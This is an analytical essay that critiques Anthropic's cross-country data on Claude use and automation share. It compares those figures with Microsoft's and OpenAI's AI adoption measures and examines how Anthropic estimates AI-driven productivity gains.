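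The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concluded from these figures that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice. Survivorship bias could produce the same figures without anybody learning anything, because the sample contains only people who still use Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half like to hand over whole tasks and succeed 60% of the time, and half like to iterate and succeed 80% of the time. Six months later, 20 of the delegators and 40 of the iterators remain, with the same habits and success rates as before. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the group's success rate has still risen from 70% to 73%, and delegators have shrunk from half of the group to a third.

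Which explanation is right makes little difference to the country comparison. Users who have left don't count toward their country's automation share, and the early adopters who remain delegate less. A country with more of these early adopters among its users should therefore have a lower automation share.

Tenure depends on when people signed up, not on how early they did so compared with others in their country. A Nigerian programmer who joined last month may be an early adopter in Nigeria and still count as a newer user. Low-use countries might have more of these newer users, which would raise their automation shares.

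Differences in user tenure could explain at most part of the gap. Even if every Indian conversation came from a newcomer and every American one from an experienced user, the gap would be about eight points, compared with the roughly ten implied by the August regression. A realistic difference in the mix of users would account for two or three points. Tenure also has almost no relationship with AI autonomy, which averaged 3.42 for newer users and 3.40 for experienced ones, so it can't explain why people in low-use countries give Claude more autonomy.

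Anthropic could test whether user tenure explains the gap by publishing each country's automation share separately for newer and experienced users. If India's share were still about ten points higher than the US share in both groups, tenure would not be the cause.

### Coursework and personal use

Anthropic found in November 2025 that coursework takes a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, while work and personal use take larger shares in richer ones. Indonesia had the highest share of coursework. Anthropic notes that Microsoft found a similar pattern for school and leisure.

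Anthropic offers several reasons. Students may manage with a free plan more easily than software engineers. People in richer countries may have more free time and steadier internet access, which make it easier to use AI for things they don't strictly need. Personal use may also grow as AI spreads beyond the technical users who tend to adopt it first.

Whether more coursework means more automation depends on how often students ask for finished work instead of explanations. In its June 2026 data on what conversations produce, Anthropic found that 21% of coursework conversations produced a document or report and 20% an explanation. Among personal conversations, 6% produced a document, 25% an explanation and 22% a recommendation. Students seem to ask for finished texts more often than people with personal questions do. But they may go through several drafts, so the type of output doesn't determine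 the collaboration mode.

The effect is probably modest. Suppose coursework makes up 30% of conversations in a low-use country and 10% in a high-use one, and the automation share of coursework is 15 points higher than that of the use it replaces. The difference in coursework would add three points to the gap in automation share between the two countries. The task-mix adjustment would remove some of this, because Claude matches much coursework to teaching tasks, but not all of it, because a student's essay and a copywriter's article can match the same editing task.

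Coursework may have mattered more than usual in the August sample because it covers 4 to 11 August, when most American and European students were on holiday but many students in India and Indonesia had classes.

The country files from November include both purpose and automation, so anyone can add the coursework share to the regression. A more direct test would use only conversations about work. If people in low-use countries also delegate more at work, students are not the main reason for the gap.

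### Skills and education

A user has to notice what is wrong with an answer to improve it, so people with less schooling, or less training in the subject, may be more likely to accept the first reply.

Anthropic doesn't directly measure its users' education, but it has Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Across 117 countries, the average estimates for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925. Countries with more use per person also had more sophisticated prompts. Anthropic interprets this to mean that how people prompt an AI affects how useful it is to them, and that countries with more educated populations may benefit more from AI even at the same level of use.

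The correlation is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests. A prompt and its reply share a subject, and a subject such as tax law raises the level of both. The same model also rates both texts. Prompts and replies also differ in level. In the June 2026 data, Anthropic found that replies needed about one more year of schooling than prompts did. The difference was 2.6 years for image requests and close to zero for academic papers.

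The correlation also has no direct bearing on delegation. Two people can write equally sophisticated prompts about a contract, one asking Claude to draft the whole thing and the other working through it clause by clause. Anthropic compared O\*NET tasks and found that the automation share was essentially unrelated to the schooling that the prompts required. This is some evidence against the education explanation, which would predict less delegation on more demanding tasks. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the comparison is between tasks, and an experienced lawyer may still delegate less than a novice with the same contract.

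The tenure data fit the education explanation somewhat better. According to Business Data Solutions, experienced users' prompts required 12.3 years of schooling, compared with 11.5 for newer users' prompts, and experienced users delegated less. But they also used Claude more for work, so education may not be why they delegated less.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Anthropic could show a short guide on checking and refining answers to a random half of new users in several countries. If a lack of skill leads people to delegate, the guide should lower the automation share, most of all in low-use countries.

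### What people do at work

Workers in poorer countries may delegate more because AI can do more of what their jobs require. The June 2026 survey of Claude users supports this. Anthropic found that respondents in high-income countries thought AI could do a smaller share of work tasks on its own, by about ten percentage points. Respondents chose the share from five bands, so the difference is half a band if the bands were equally wide.

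Anthropic connects the greater delegation in low-use countries to the International Monetary Fund's argument about missing skills and infrastructure. AI could affect more jobs in rich countries, but it may be more likely to take over workers' tasks in poorer ones.

A bookkeeper who has good accounting software and spends much of the day advising managers on the figures can give more advice if AI prepares those figures faster. That bookkeeper would have reason to discuss the accounts with Claude. A bookkeeper whose firm needs only somebody to type up invoices would have reason to hand them over to Claude, because AI can do nearly all of that work.

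*Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a study of whole economies, estimates which tasks in each country are exposed to automation, including some forms that don't depend on AI. Exposure rises strongly with income and ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Among exposed tasks, however, the share that machines would take over without also assisting workers is higher in lower-income countries, as the IMF's argument predicts.

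*The Delegation Divide* (2026) gives a reason to expect more delegation in high-use countries instead. It rates how much of each occupation's work people could delegate to AI agents, and finds a correlation of 0.86 between a country's average rating and its Claude use per person across 101 countries. High-use countries therefore tend to have more work that suits delegation, which on its own should raise their automation shares. The paper cautions that Anthropic's figures count conversations, not delegated work. It also used Anthropic's models to produce the ratings, so the correlation may partly reflect how those models rate their own abilities.

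Neither study provides much evidence about the people who use Claude in poor countries. Farmers and market traders weigh heavily in a national average but may hardly appear in the usage logs. The survey is better in this respect because its respondents were users, but its ten-point difference could have other explanations. People who delegated more also reported that AI could do more of their work, and they may have learned this by delegating. If so, heavier delegation in poorer countries could have caused the difference, rather than the other way around. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience also gave answers about ten points lower than those in their first year of work, so younger respondents in poorer countries could account for some of the difference.

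The task-mix adjustment also limits this explanation. It already compares countries on the same O\*NET tasks, so the explanation holds only if the work differs within a task. Outsourcing could cause such a difference. An Indian contractor who receives a detailed specification from an American client can pass it whole to Claude, while the client may have spent an hour with Claude working out what to ask for. Both conversations could be classified under the same programming task, with the contractor's counted as automation and the client's as augmentation.

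Anthropic could look for differences in the work itself by comparing survey respondents in different countries who have the same occupation and experience. It would also need to ask them how much of their work arrives as complete instructions. If the gap in automation shrank among people who receive similar instructions, differences in the work would be a likely cause.

### Automated coding may have left the chat data

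The gap between countries could also come from programmers moving automated work to Claude Code and the API, which the country figures leave out. Heavy use of Claude Code costs money, so programmers in richer countries may have moved sooner. If they did, chat in those countries would look more collaborative even though people delegated as much as before. Anthropic has published no country breakdown that would confirm this hypothesis.

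Suppose people in each of two countries have 100 conversations on Claude.ai, 50 of which are automation. Programmers in the richer country then move 20 automated coding conversations to Claude Code. That leaves 80 conversations on Claude.ai, 30 of which are automation, so the country's automation share there falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though its people still delegate 50 tasks out of 100.

Adjusting for task mix doesn't solve the problem. The next table assumes that 40 of each country's original conversations were about coding and the global automation rates are 75% for coding and one third for everything else.

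| Country | Coding chats (automated) | Other chats (automated) | Actual automation share | Expected automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding stays in chat | 40 (30) | 60 (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Some coding moves | 20 (10) | 60 (20) | 37.5% | 43.75% |

The expected share falls in the second country because coding now makes up less of its chat, and this accounts for half of the 12.5-point gap. The other half remains because the programmers moved only automated conversations out of chat, and the coding that remains there is less automated than coding worldwide. In the regression, this half would appear as a difference in how people like to use AI.

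Moving coding out of chat seems to have had only a small effect in August 2025. If high-use countries had already moved a lot of it, coding should have made up much less of their conversations. Appel and colleagues found that coding's share fell by only 0.7 percentage points per unit of AUI, which was not statistically significant. High-use countries may have had more programmers to begin with, though, which would hide some of the decline.

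Use is highest in US states with many programmers, and those states should have moved the most automated coding out of chat. That should give them lower automation shares, but Anthropic found no significant relationship between use and automation share across states in November. Claude Code was also less than six months old at the time of the August sample, so product choice may matter more in later data than it did for the original finding.

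Anthropic may already have the data for a good test, because it linked the June survey to each respondent's sessions in several products. It could calculate each respondent's automation share from chat alone and from all the products, then compare the averages by country. If people in poorer countries delegated more in chat but not overall, product choice would explain the gap. The respondents aren't typical users, but both calculations would cover the same people.

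### Price, message limits and language

Free plans limit how many messages people can send, and every follow-up counts toward the limit. If the baker is close to hers, she may put all her instructions into the first message and make the letter's tone firmer herself instead of asking for a revision. The conversation then counts as directive. Slow or unreliable connections also give people a reason to avoid long exchanges.

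Free users are probably more common in poorer countries. A subscription at the same dollar price costs about 33 times as large a share of output per working-age adult in India as in the United States. But free plans could also reduce automation, because they give less access to the most capable models, and weaker answers may need more corrections.

Comparing automation shares for free and paid accounts within a country would show whether free users delegate more, although people who pay may also have different jobs. A change in the message limit or a lower local price would be a better test, because Anthropic could compare the same accounts before and after. If price is the cause, people should iterate more once extra messages become cheaper.

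Language could matter even if Claude classifies every conversation correctly. Someone who writes English as a second language may ask for a complete cover letter and send it unchanged because they find it hard to judge the tone, while a native speaker might revise the same letter three times. Appel and colleagues found that requests for translation and language learning were 6.4 times as common in Brazil as worldwide. The task-mix adjustment should account for most plain translation, but not for two people handling the same cover letter differently.

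Price and language could each explain the contrast with US states, since Americans in every state mostly see the same prices and write in English. To separate the two, Anthropic could compare conversations in different languages from the same accounts. An Indian user who writes to Claude in both Hindi and English has the same plan, education and experience in either language. If such users delegated more in one language on similar tasks, price could not explain the difference.

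## Do other companies' data show the same pattern?

AI use also rises with national income in Microsoft's estimates, and OpenAI's ChatGPT data suggest the same. Anthropic's finding on delegation is harder to check because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sorts conversations into automation and augmentation.

Microsoft estimates what percentage of working-age people use any of the main AI services. OpenAI publishes ChatGPT statistics under the name Signals, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages sent per person. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) classifies conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot but compares occupations rather than countries.

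| Data | What it counts | How it sorts use | Result by income or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | Conversations per working-age adult | Five collaboration modes | Richer countries use Claude more |
| Microsoft, AI User Share | People aged 15 to 64 who use AI | Not at all | Richer countries have more users, but the rise slows at high incomes |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Messages per person | Asking, doing or expressing | Use has grown faster in less developed countries |
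| Microsoft, Copilot | Conversations | The user's goal and the AI's action | No comparison |

### How Microsoft estimates the share of AI users

Microsoft can see which AI services people visit on many Windows computers, but not on most phones or on other companies' computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* explains how it scales up from these records to a whole population:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

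The first term comes from diagnostic data, which show visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. Presumably, then, someone who uses a computer every day and opens ChatGPT once can count as an AI user.

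Windows users can refuse to send diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe most do. Where the share who agree is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's observed rate of AI use with the global rate. For example, if 40% of a country's observed users use AI, compared with 20% globally, and the country's agreement rate is half the world average, Microsoft uses 30%.

For the second term, Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share and then by the working-age population. It rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The last term is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, from the analytics firm StatCounter. Microsoft assumes this ratio is the same for AI as for the rest of the web.

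Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and its device score is 0.4. The desktop estimate is then 12% of the working-age population. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, the mobile estimate is 18%. Some people use both, so Microsoft subtracts the product of the two figures, about 2%, which gives 28%. This assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. If all the desktop users also used AI on a phone, the true share would be 18%. *Measuring AI Diffusion* says the assumption may lead to a slight overestimate, but in this example the error could be up to ten points.

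Of the 147 economies in the data, 111 have their own estimates. Countries with too little data get a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have an AI User Share of 8.71%, although Ghana's GDP per capita is more than three times Niger's.

### AI users and national income

In data up to June 2025, the rank correlation between Microsoft's AI User Share and GDP per capita was 0.83. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank countries in the same order. Microsoft's method and products are very different from Anthropic's, so this is good evidence that the link between income and use isn't specific to Claude.

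However, the method itself produces some of the correlation. If 30% of Windows users used AI in every country, the AI User Share would still tend to be higher in rich countries, because they have more computers per person. That is reasonable for a measure of the whole population, since people without a device can't use AI. But the mobile adjustment may not fully account for people who only have a phone.

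Microsoft fits a log-linear trend, in which each doubling of GDP per capita goes with the same percentage-point increase in AI User Share. A rough estimate from its country table is about five points per doubling. AI User Share averages 9% in India, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire and Nicaragua, where GDP per capita is around $2,500, and 30% in Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, Germany and Israel, where it is around $54,000.

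Between these two groups, the implied income elasticity is about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for Claude. A lower figure makes sense because Microsoft counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. If people in rich countries are more likely to use AI and use it more often, the number of conversations will rise faster with income than the number of users.

The AI User Share was less than twice as high in the United States (26.3%) as in India (14.2%), but Claude use per working-age adult was about 13 times as high. The United States therefore had about seven times as many Claude conversations per AI user. This may be partly because Americans who use AI use it more heavily, and partly because Indians are more likely to choose another product. Treating the AUI as a measure of overall AI use would greatly overstate the gap between the two countries.

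*Measuring AI Diffusion* also finds that the increase slows at higher incomes. Most rich countries, apart from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, had shares between 25% and 45%, and the paper suggests there may be a ceiling under current conditions. Some of this slowdown could come from the method. Blending pulls European countries toward the global average, which lowers their figures if their true use is above it. The device score also appears to stop rising at the 90th percentile.

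Later figures make a fixed ceiling less likely. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), AI adoption had reached about 48% in Norway, Ireland and France. Microsoft published the second-quarter edition on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency, reports that edition's figures as 18.8% for the world, 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reports 40.6% for South Korea, 33.0% for the United States and 24.7% for Japan in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

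South Korea's share was 25.9% a year earlier, so use can rise quickly without a matching change in income. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea rose sharply after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other things changed in the same months.

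### Which countries lead depends on the measure

Microsoft and Anthropic rank rich countries very differently. The table compares Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 with the Claude scores for November 2025.

| Country | People who use AI (Microsoft) | AUI (Claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.9% | 4.19 |
| France | 44.0% | 2.66 |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 2.59 |
| Australia | 36.9% | 3.27 |
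| Israel | 36.1% | 4.90 |
| Canada | 35.0% | 3.15 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 3.12 |
| United States | 28.3% | 3.69 |

The rank correlation between Microsoft's and Anthropic's measures across these eight countries is about −0.1. The United States ranks last in Microsoft's column and third in Anthropic's, while France ranks much higher in Microsoft's than in Anthropic's. Eight countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the rankings differ enough to show that a country's AUI does not reliably indicate how many of its people use AI. Income predicts both measures across the full range from poor to rich countries, but much less among rich countries alone.

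The Gulf states are another example. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking by a wide margin, but Claude use in the Gulf is lower than expected for the region's income. Local preferences for other products or Microsoft's assumptions about devices and phones could explain the difference.

### Internet access and the income gap

Much of the difference between rich and poor countries in Microsoft's data comes from internet access. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, a ratio of 1.8. Microsoft also reports that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South had internet access. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which reduces the ratio to 1.3.

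*Measuring AI Diffusion* also reports AI use among people with internet access. Among economies with their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access had an average of 23% of people online using AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Pakistan, 10% of the working-age population used AI, but 33% of those online did. The paper concludes that the main barrier in these countries is a lack of access rather than a lack of demand.

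This conclusion is probably too strong. Where only a third of people are online, those people are likely to be richer, younger and better educated, so the next third to get online may use AI less. The paper acknowledges that newly connected people may differ from early adopters. The figures for the least connected countries also depend most on Microsoft's adjustments, which extrapolate from a small sample of Windows users to a population that mostly uses phones or has no device.

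### ChatGPT and the question of catching up

OpenAI's data are less useful for estimating an elasticity because its country comparison gives only ranks, so the gap between first and second place could be 1% or 50%. OpenAI also divides messages by the total population, not the working-age population, which lowers the scores of countries with many children.

*Global Automation Atlas*, the study of task exposure in 124 economies, provides indirect evidence on whether ChatGPT use rises with income. Its October 2026 version reports a correlation of 0.885 across 109 countries between a country's ChatGPT ranking and the share of tasks exposed to automation. The correlation drops to 0.162 when the researchers control for GDP per capita, internet use and region. A drop this large implies that those three factors together account for at least 78% of the variation in the ranking. The correlations don't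 show how much of that is due to income alone, but ChatGPT use very likely rises with income.

OpenAI's reports emphasize growth. The company's first large study of ChatGPT conversations, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), found that use was growing faster in poorer countries than in wealthy ones, according to the Albany Advertiser, which notes that the study didn't list use by country. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, June 2026) found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in countries with a lower Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and life expectancy, according to Search Engine Journal.

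In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that the adoption gap was closing, based on changes in countries' rank between the first and second quarters of 2026. The largest gains were in Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, which are not poor countries. Microsoft's table puts GDP per capita at about $17,000 in Costa Rica and about $8,000 in Peru, compared with $2,500 in India. A country can also rise in the ranking while the gap between the top and the bottom grows.

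Microsoft reaches the opposite conclusion, that the gap is widening. The next table shows its figures, with the ratio added.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

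The gap in adoption between the North and the South has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter edition that adoption in the North was growing "more than twice as fast", which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). In relative terms, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and in the second quarter it grew slightly faster in the South.

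OpenAI's result is compatible with this. It measures growth from July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and probably had few users in poor countries. Suppose use rises from 1% to 4% of people in one country and from 10% to 25% in another. Use has grown faster in the first country in relative terms, but the gap has widened from nine percentage points to 21. ChatGPT may also have gained users in poor countries who were already using another AI product. Microsoft's ratio is better evidence for AI as a whole, and it shows neither catching up nor much divergence over the past year. Anthropic's data on Claude give a similar picture.

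OpenAI's figures for India also partly match Anthropic's findings on which tasks people use AI for. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reports that coding questions were nearly three times as common there as in the median country, and questions about education and learning nearly twice as common. Indian use of Claude also leans heavily toward coding, and coursework makes up more of Claude use in poorer countries. But Indians used ChatGPT for work slightly more than people elsewhere (35% against 30%), whereas Anthropic found that work makes up more of Claude use in richer countries. India has an unusually large software industry, so it may not be typical of countries at its income level.

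### Why "doing" is not the same as automation

OpenAI uses a language model to sort each sampled message into one of three categories. The instructions OpenAI publishes with the data define "asking" as seeking information or advice, and "doing" as requesting output that ChatGPT mainly creates, such as an email or computer code. "Expressing" covers messages that do neither, such as a remark about the user's day.

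"Doing" describes the kind of help the user wants, not how much the user takes part, so it is not the same as automation. Suppose the baker asks for a letter to her supplier about the late flour, then asks for a firmer tone and a mention of the contract, and finally asks whether the contract lets her refuse the next delivery. The three schemes would probably classify this conversation as follows.

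| Scheme | What gets a label | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole conversation | Task iteration, which counts as augmentation |
| OpenAI | Each message, read in context | Doing for the two requests about the letter, asking for the question about the contract |
| Copilot | The user's goal and the AI's action, separately | Goal: resolve a problem with a supplier. Action: write a letter and explain contract terms |

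Most of the baker's messages count as doing in OpenAI's terms, yet Anthropic would classify the conversation as augmentation. The reverse can happen when a programmer keeps pasting in error messages and asking why the script still fails. OpenAI may count those messages as asking, but Anthropic would classify the conversation as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation.

The Copilot scheme instead compares the user's goal with the AI's action, which shows whether the AI does the work or helps a person do it. If the baker asks what a good complaint letter contains, her goal is to write a letter but the AI's action is to explain how. If she asks for the letter itself, the goal and the action are nearly the same. But the scheme doesn't distinguish a letter she copies at once from one she revises three times, because the AI writes the letter in both cases.

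Counting messages instead of conversations can make the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose people in each of two countries have 100 conversations, half of them requests for a letter and half single questions that count as learning. Everybody in the first country accepts the first draft of the letter, while everybody in the second asks for three revisions.

| Country | "Doing" messages | All messages | Share of doing | Automation share |
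|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts first drafts | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Revises three times | 200 | 250 | 80% | 0% |

A country with no automation can have far more "doing" messages than one that automates, because every revision is another request for output. Finding more "doing" messages in low-income countries would therefore not confirm Anthropic's result, and finding fewer would not contradict it.

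OpenAI's August 2026 announcement reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work, but it doesn't compare the share of "doing" in rich and poor countries. The first version of the Signals data gave the three categories only for the world as a whole and, in one chart, for India. It drew on 100,000 messages a month, so a country that sent 0.5% of them would have had about 500, enough for a margin of error of around four percentage points in a single month.

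### Exposed work and use of Claude

*Global Automation Atlas* also compares its estimates with Claude use in 95 countries, again controlling for GDP per capita, internet use and region. The table gives the partial correlations for two of its measures: the share of all tasks exposed to automation, and the share of exposed tasks for which AI is central.

| Use | Exposed tasks | Exposed tasks that depend on AI |
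|---|---|---|
| Claude, work-related share | 0.469 | 0.503 |
| Claude, use per person | −0.156 | −0.116 |
| ChatGPT, work-related share | 0.403 | 0.472 |
| ChatGPT, rank by use per person | 0.162 | 0.220 |

In countries where work is more exposed to AI, people devote a larger share of their AI use to work than people in otherwise similar countries do. The result is more convincing because it is about the same for both products. The correlation is at most about 0.5, so exposure explains at most about a quarter of the remaining variation.

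Exposure is much less closely related to how much people use AI. After adjusting for income, internet access and region, its correlations with Claude use per person are slightly negative, and with 95 countries they could easily be due to chance. Without the adjustment they are above 0.6, so most of the apparent link comes from those three factors. This weakens the idea that rich countries use Claude more because they have more work that AI can do, but doesn't rule it out. The kinds of work a country does are part of what makes it rich, so adjusting for income also removes some of their effect.

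The study also checks whether people bring Claude the work rated as exposed in their country. They do for broad work activities, with standardized coefficients of about 0.2, but the coefficient for single O\*NET tasks is only about 0.02. A Google model made the ratings, so Claude is not the source of both the ratings and the usage data. However, a second model's ratings of whether a task was exposed matched the Google model's in only 75% of cases, and errors of this size would tend to weaken the correlations.

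### Testing the delegation finding outside Anthropic

None of these comparisons tests whether people in low-use countries delegate a larger share of their tasks. Microsoft's AI User Share doesn't show how people use AI, OpenAI's categories measure something other than delegation, and *Global Automation Atlas* uses Anthropic's figures on work and total use but not its automation share. The link between income and use has independent support, but the delegation finding still comes from only one company's product and classifier.

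OpenAI could test for the same pattern without releasing any conversations. Anthropic has published the wording of its question about collaboration modes, so OpenAI could apply that question to whole ChatGPT conversations and report the automation share by country, adjusted for task mix. Outside researchers could try a smaller version of the test on public collections of chatbot conversations, some of which record the user's country, although their contributors aren't typical users.

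Data from ChatGPT would be especially informative because its users are less concentrated among programmers. If low-use countries again had higher automation shares, it would be less likely that the pattern arises because programmers in rich countries have moved their automated work to Claude Code. Otherwise, the pattern might be specific to Claude's users. Having two different models label the same conversations would also show whether the result depends on how Claude labels them.

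## Can usage shares be turned into estimates of productivity?

Anthropic has used its logs to estimate how much AI could raise productivity in the United States. The estimate depends on how much time AI saves on each task and on that task's share of wages. It doesn't use the automation share, and the amount of use matters only because Anthropic leaves out tasks with too few conversations. A similar estimate for other countries would need local data that usage logs don't contain.

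### From minutes saved to national output

The method comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user took with AI. Anthropic then took the median of these estimates for each O\*NET task.

If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and ten with it, the speedup is six. Anthropic takes the natural logarithm of the speedup and weights it by the task's share of all US wages:

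gain in labor productivity ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

A task's share of wages is its occupation's share of the national wage bill multiplied by the fraction of their working time that people in the occupation spend on the task. The wage bill comes from government statistics, but Claude estimates the time fractions. For example, it estimates that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tasks that don't appear in the sample count as having no gain.

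Hulten's theorem is the reason for adding up tasks this way. When one part of the economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by about the improvement times that part's size relative to the whole economy. For example, a 1% improvement in an activity that makes up 2% of the economy raises output by about 0.02%.

Suppose a task accounts for 2% of wages and AI makes it six times as fast. The natural logarithm of six is 1.79, and 2% of that is 0.036, so output per hour of work rises by about 3.6%. Anthropic assumes that AI takes ten years to reach everyone who does the task, so the gain adds about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.

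The 3.6% gain in output per hour depends on Anthropic's assumption that firms respond by investing in more capital. If wages are 60% of national income, the task makes up 1.2% of the economy, and Hulten's theorem gives a direct gain of about 2.2% without that investment.

Adding up the gains across all tasks, Anthropic estimates that AI would raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, which is about the rate at which productivity has grown since 2019. After ten years, output per hour would be about 20% higher than otherwise. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, and general and operations managers for about 6%.

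Anthropic calls this an exercise rather than a prediction. The exercise assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years but that models never improve beyond those of November 2025, which newer models have already surpassed.

### How reliable are the time estimates?

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against records for 1,000 software tasks. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The result is respectable given that Claude saw only each task's title and description, but it covers only software work.

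The estimates of how long a task takes with AI are probably less reliable, because Claude can't see what happens after the conversation. If the user spends another 30 minutes checking the result, the task in the example takes 40 minutes instead of ten. The speedup then falls from a factor of six to 1.5, and the gain in output from 3.6% to 0.8%.

Randomized trials have generally found smaller time savings than the 80% that Claude estimates on average. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some trials found that AI made people slower. With a 40% time saving, the gain from the invented task would be 1.0%. Many of these trials used older models, so they may understate what current models can do.

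Economists disagree so much about the total largely because some use trial results and others use Claude's own estimates. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Anthropic's calculation with a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. It finds that the two use nearly the same figures for the share of work that AI affects and for labor's share of income. The whole gap comes from the gain per task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments.

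### What changes the result

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Anthropic gives a range for each of the two elasticities. The table uses one end of each range for Claude.ai and the other for the API, because Anthropic remarks that the API figures respond more strongly.

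| Assumption | Claude.ai (points a year) | API (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discount for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complements, with the discount | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks are substitutes (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Rare tasks included | about 5 | not given |

To account for failed tasks, Anthropic multiplies the logarithm of each task's speedup by the share of attempts that Claude rates as successful. On Claude.ai, this share was 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% for college-level tasks. In the API, it was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. With a success rate of two thirds, the gain from the invented task drops from 3.6% to 2.4%.

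This discount may be too small, because it assumes that a failed attempt takes no time. Suppose the user spends ten minutes with Claude every time, and then another 60 minutes doing the work alone in the third of cases that fail. The average time is 30 minutes, the speedup is two, and the gain is only 1.4%. Anthropic's method makes more sense if a task has many parts and people use AI only for the parts it does well, because the success rate then approximates how much of the task AI can do.

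**Complements and substitutes.** A worker who becomes much faster at one task may not become much more productive overall. Teachers can prepare lessons faster with AI, for example, but still spend as many hours in the classroom. Anthropic represents this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It combines the speedups within each occupation as follows:

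occupation's speedup = (sum over tasks of time share × speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

An analyst might spend a fifth of the week writing reports. If AI lets the analyst write them six times as fast but doesn't help with the rest of the job, productivity rises by 20% with an elasticity of 0.5, by 43% with an elasticity of 1 and by 57% with an elasticity of 1.5. The 20% is also what the analyst would gain by using the time saved to do a little more of everything. The higher figures assume that many more reports are valuable even without more of the other work.

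Anthropic's baseline uses an elasticity of 1. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Its elasticity applies across the whole economy rather than within occupations, so the two aren't identical. Still, the lower value suggests that the two rows for complements deserve at least as much attention as the baseline estimate of 1.8.

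Anthropic's calculation includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. Including every task with at least 15 would raise the estimate to about five percentage points a year, or about 65% more output per hour after ten years.

The threshold matters so much because a task that passes it counts in full. Fixing software errors made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations in November, or about 60,000 in the sample. For both that task and one with only 200 conversations, the calculation applies the speedup to everyone in the United States who does the task. This is a large extrapolation from 200 conversations, some of which may not involve the work itself. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation matched to delivering a lecture, which may not save a teacher any time in the lecture hall.

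Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two Claude.ai samples does not independently confirm that estimate. With a fixed minimum of 15, more tasks would also qualify as the sample grew, so the estimate would rise even if people used AI no more than before.

### Why the automation share doesn't matter here

The formula does not use the collaboration mode. Suppose two people each finish an hour's work in ten minutes, one by handing the task to Claude and the other by revising three drafts with it. The first conversation counts as automation and the second as augmentation, but both have a speedup of six and add the same amount to the estimate.

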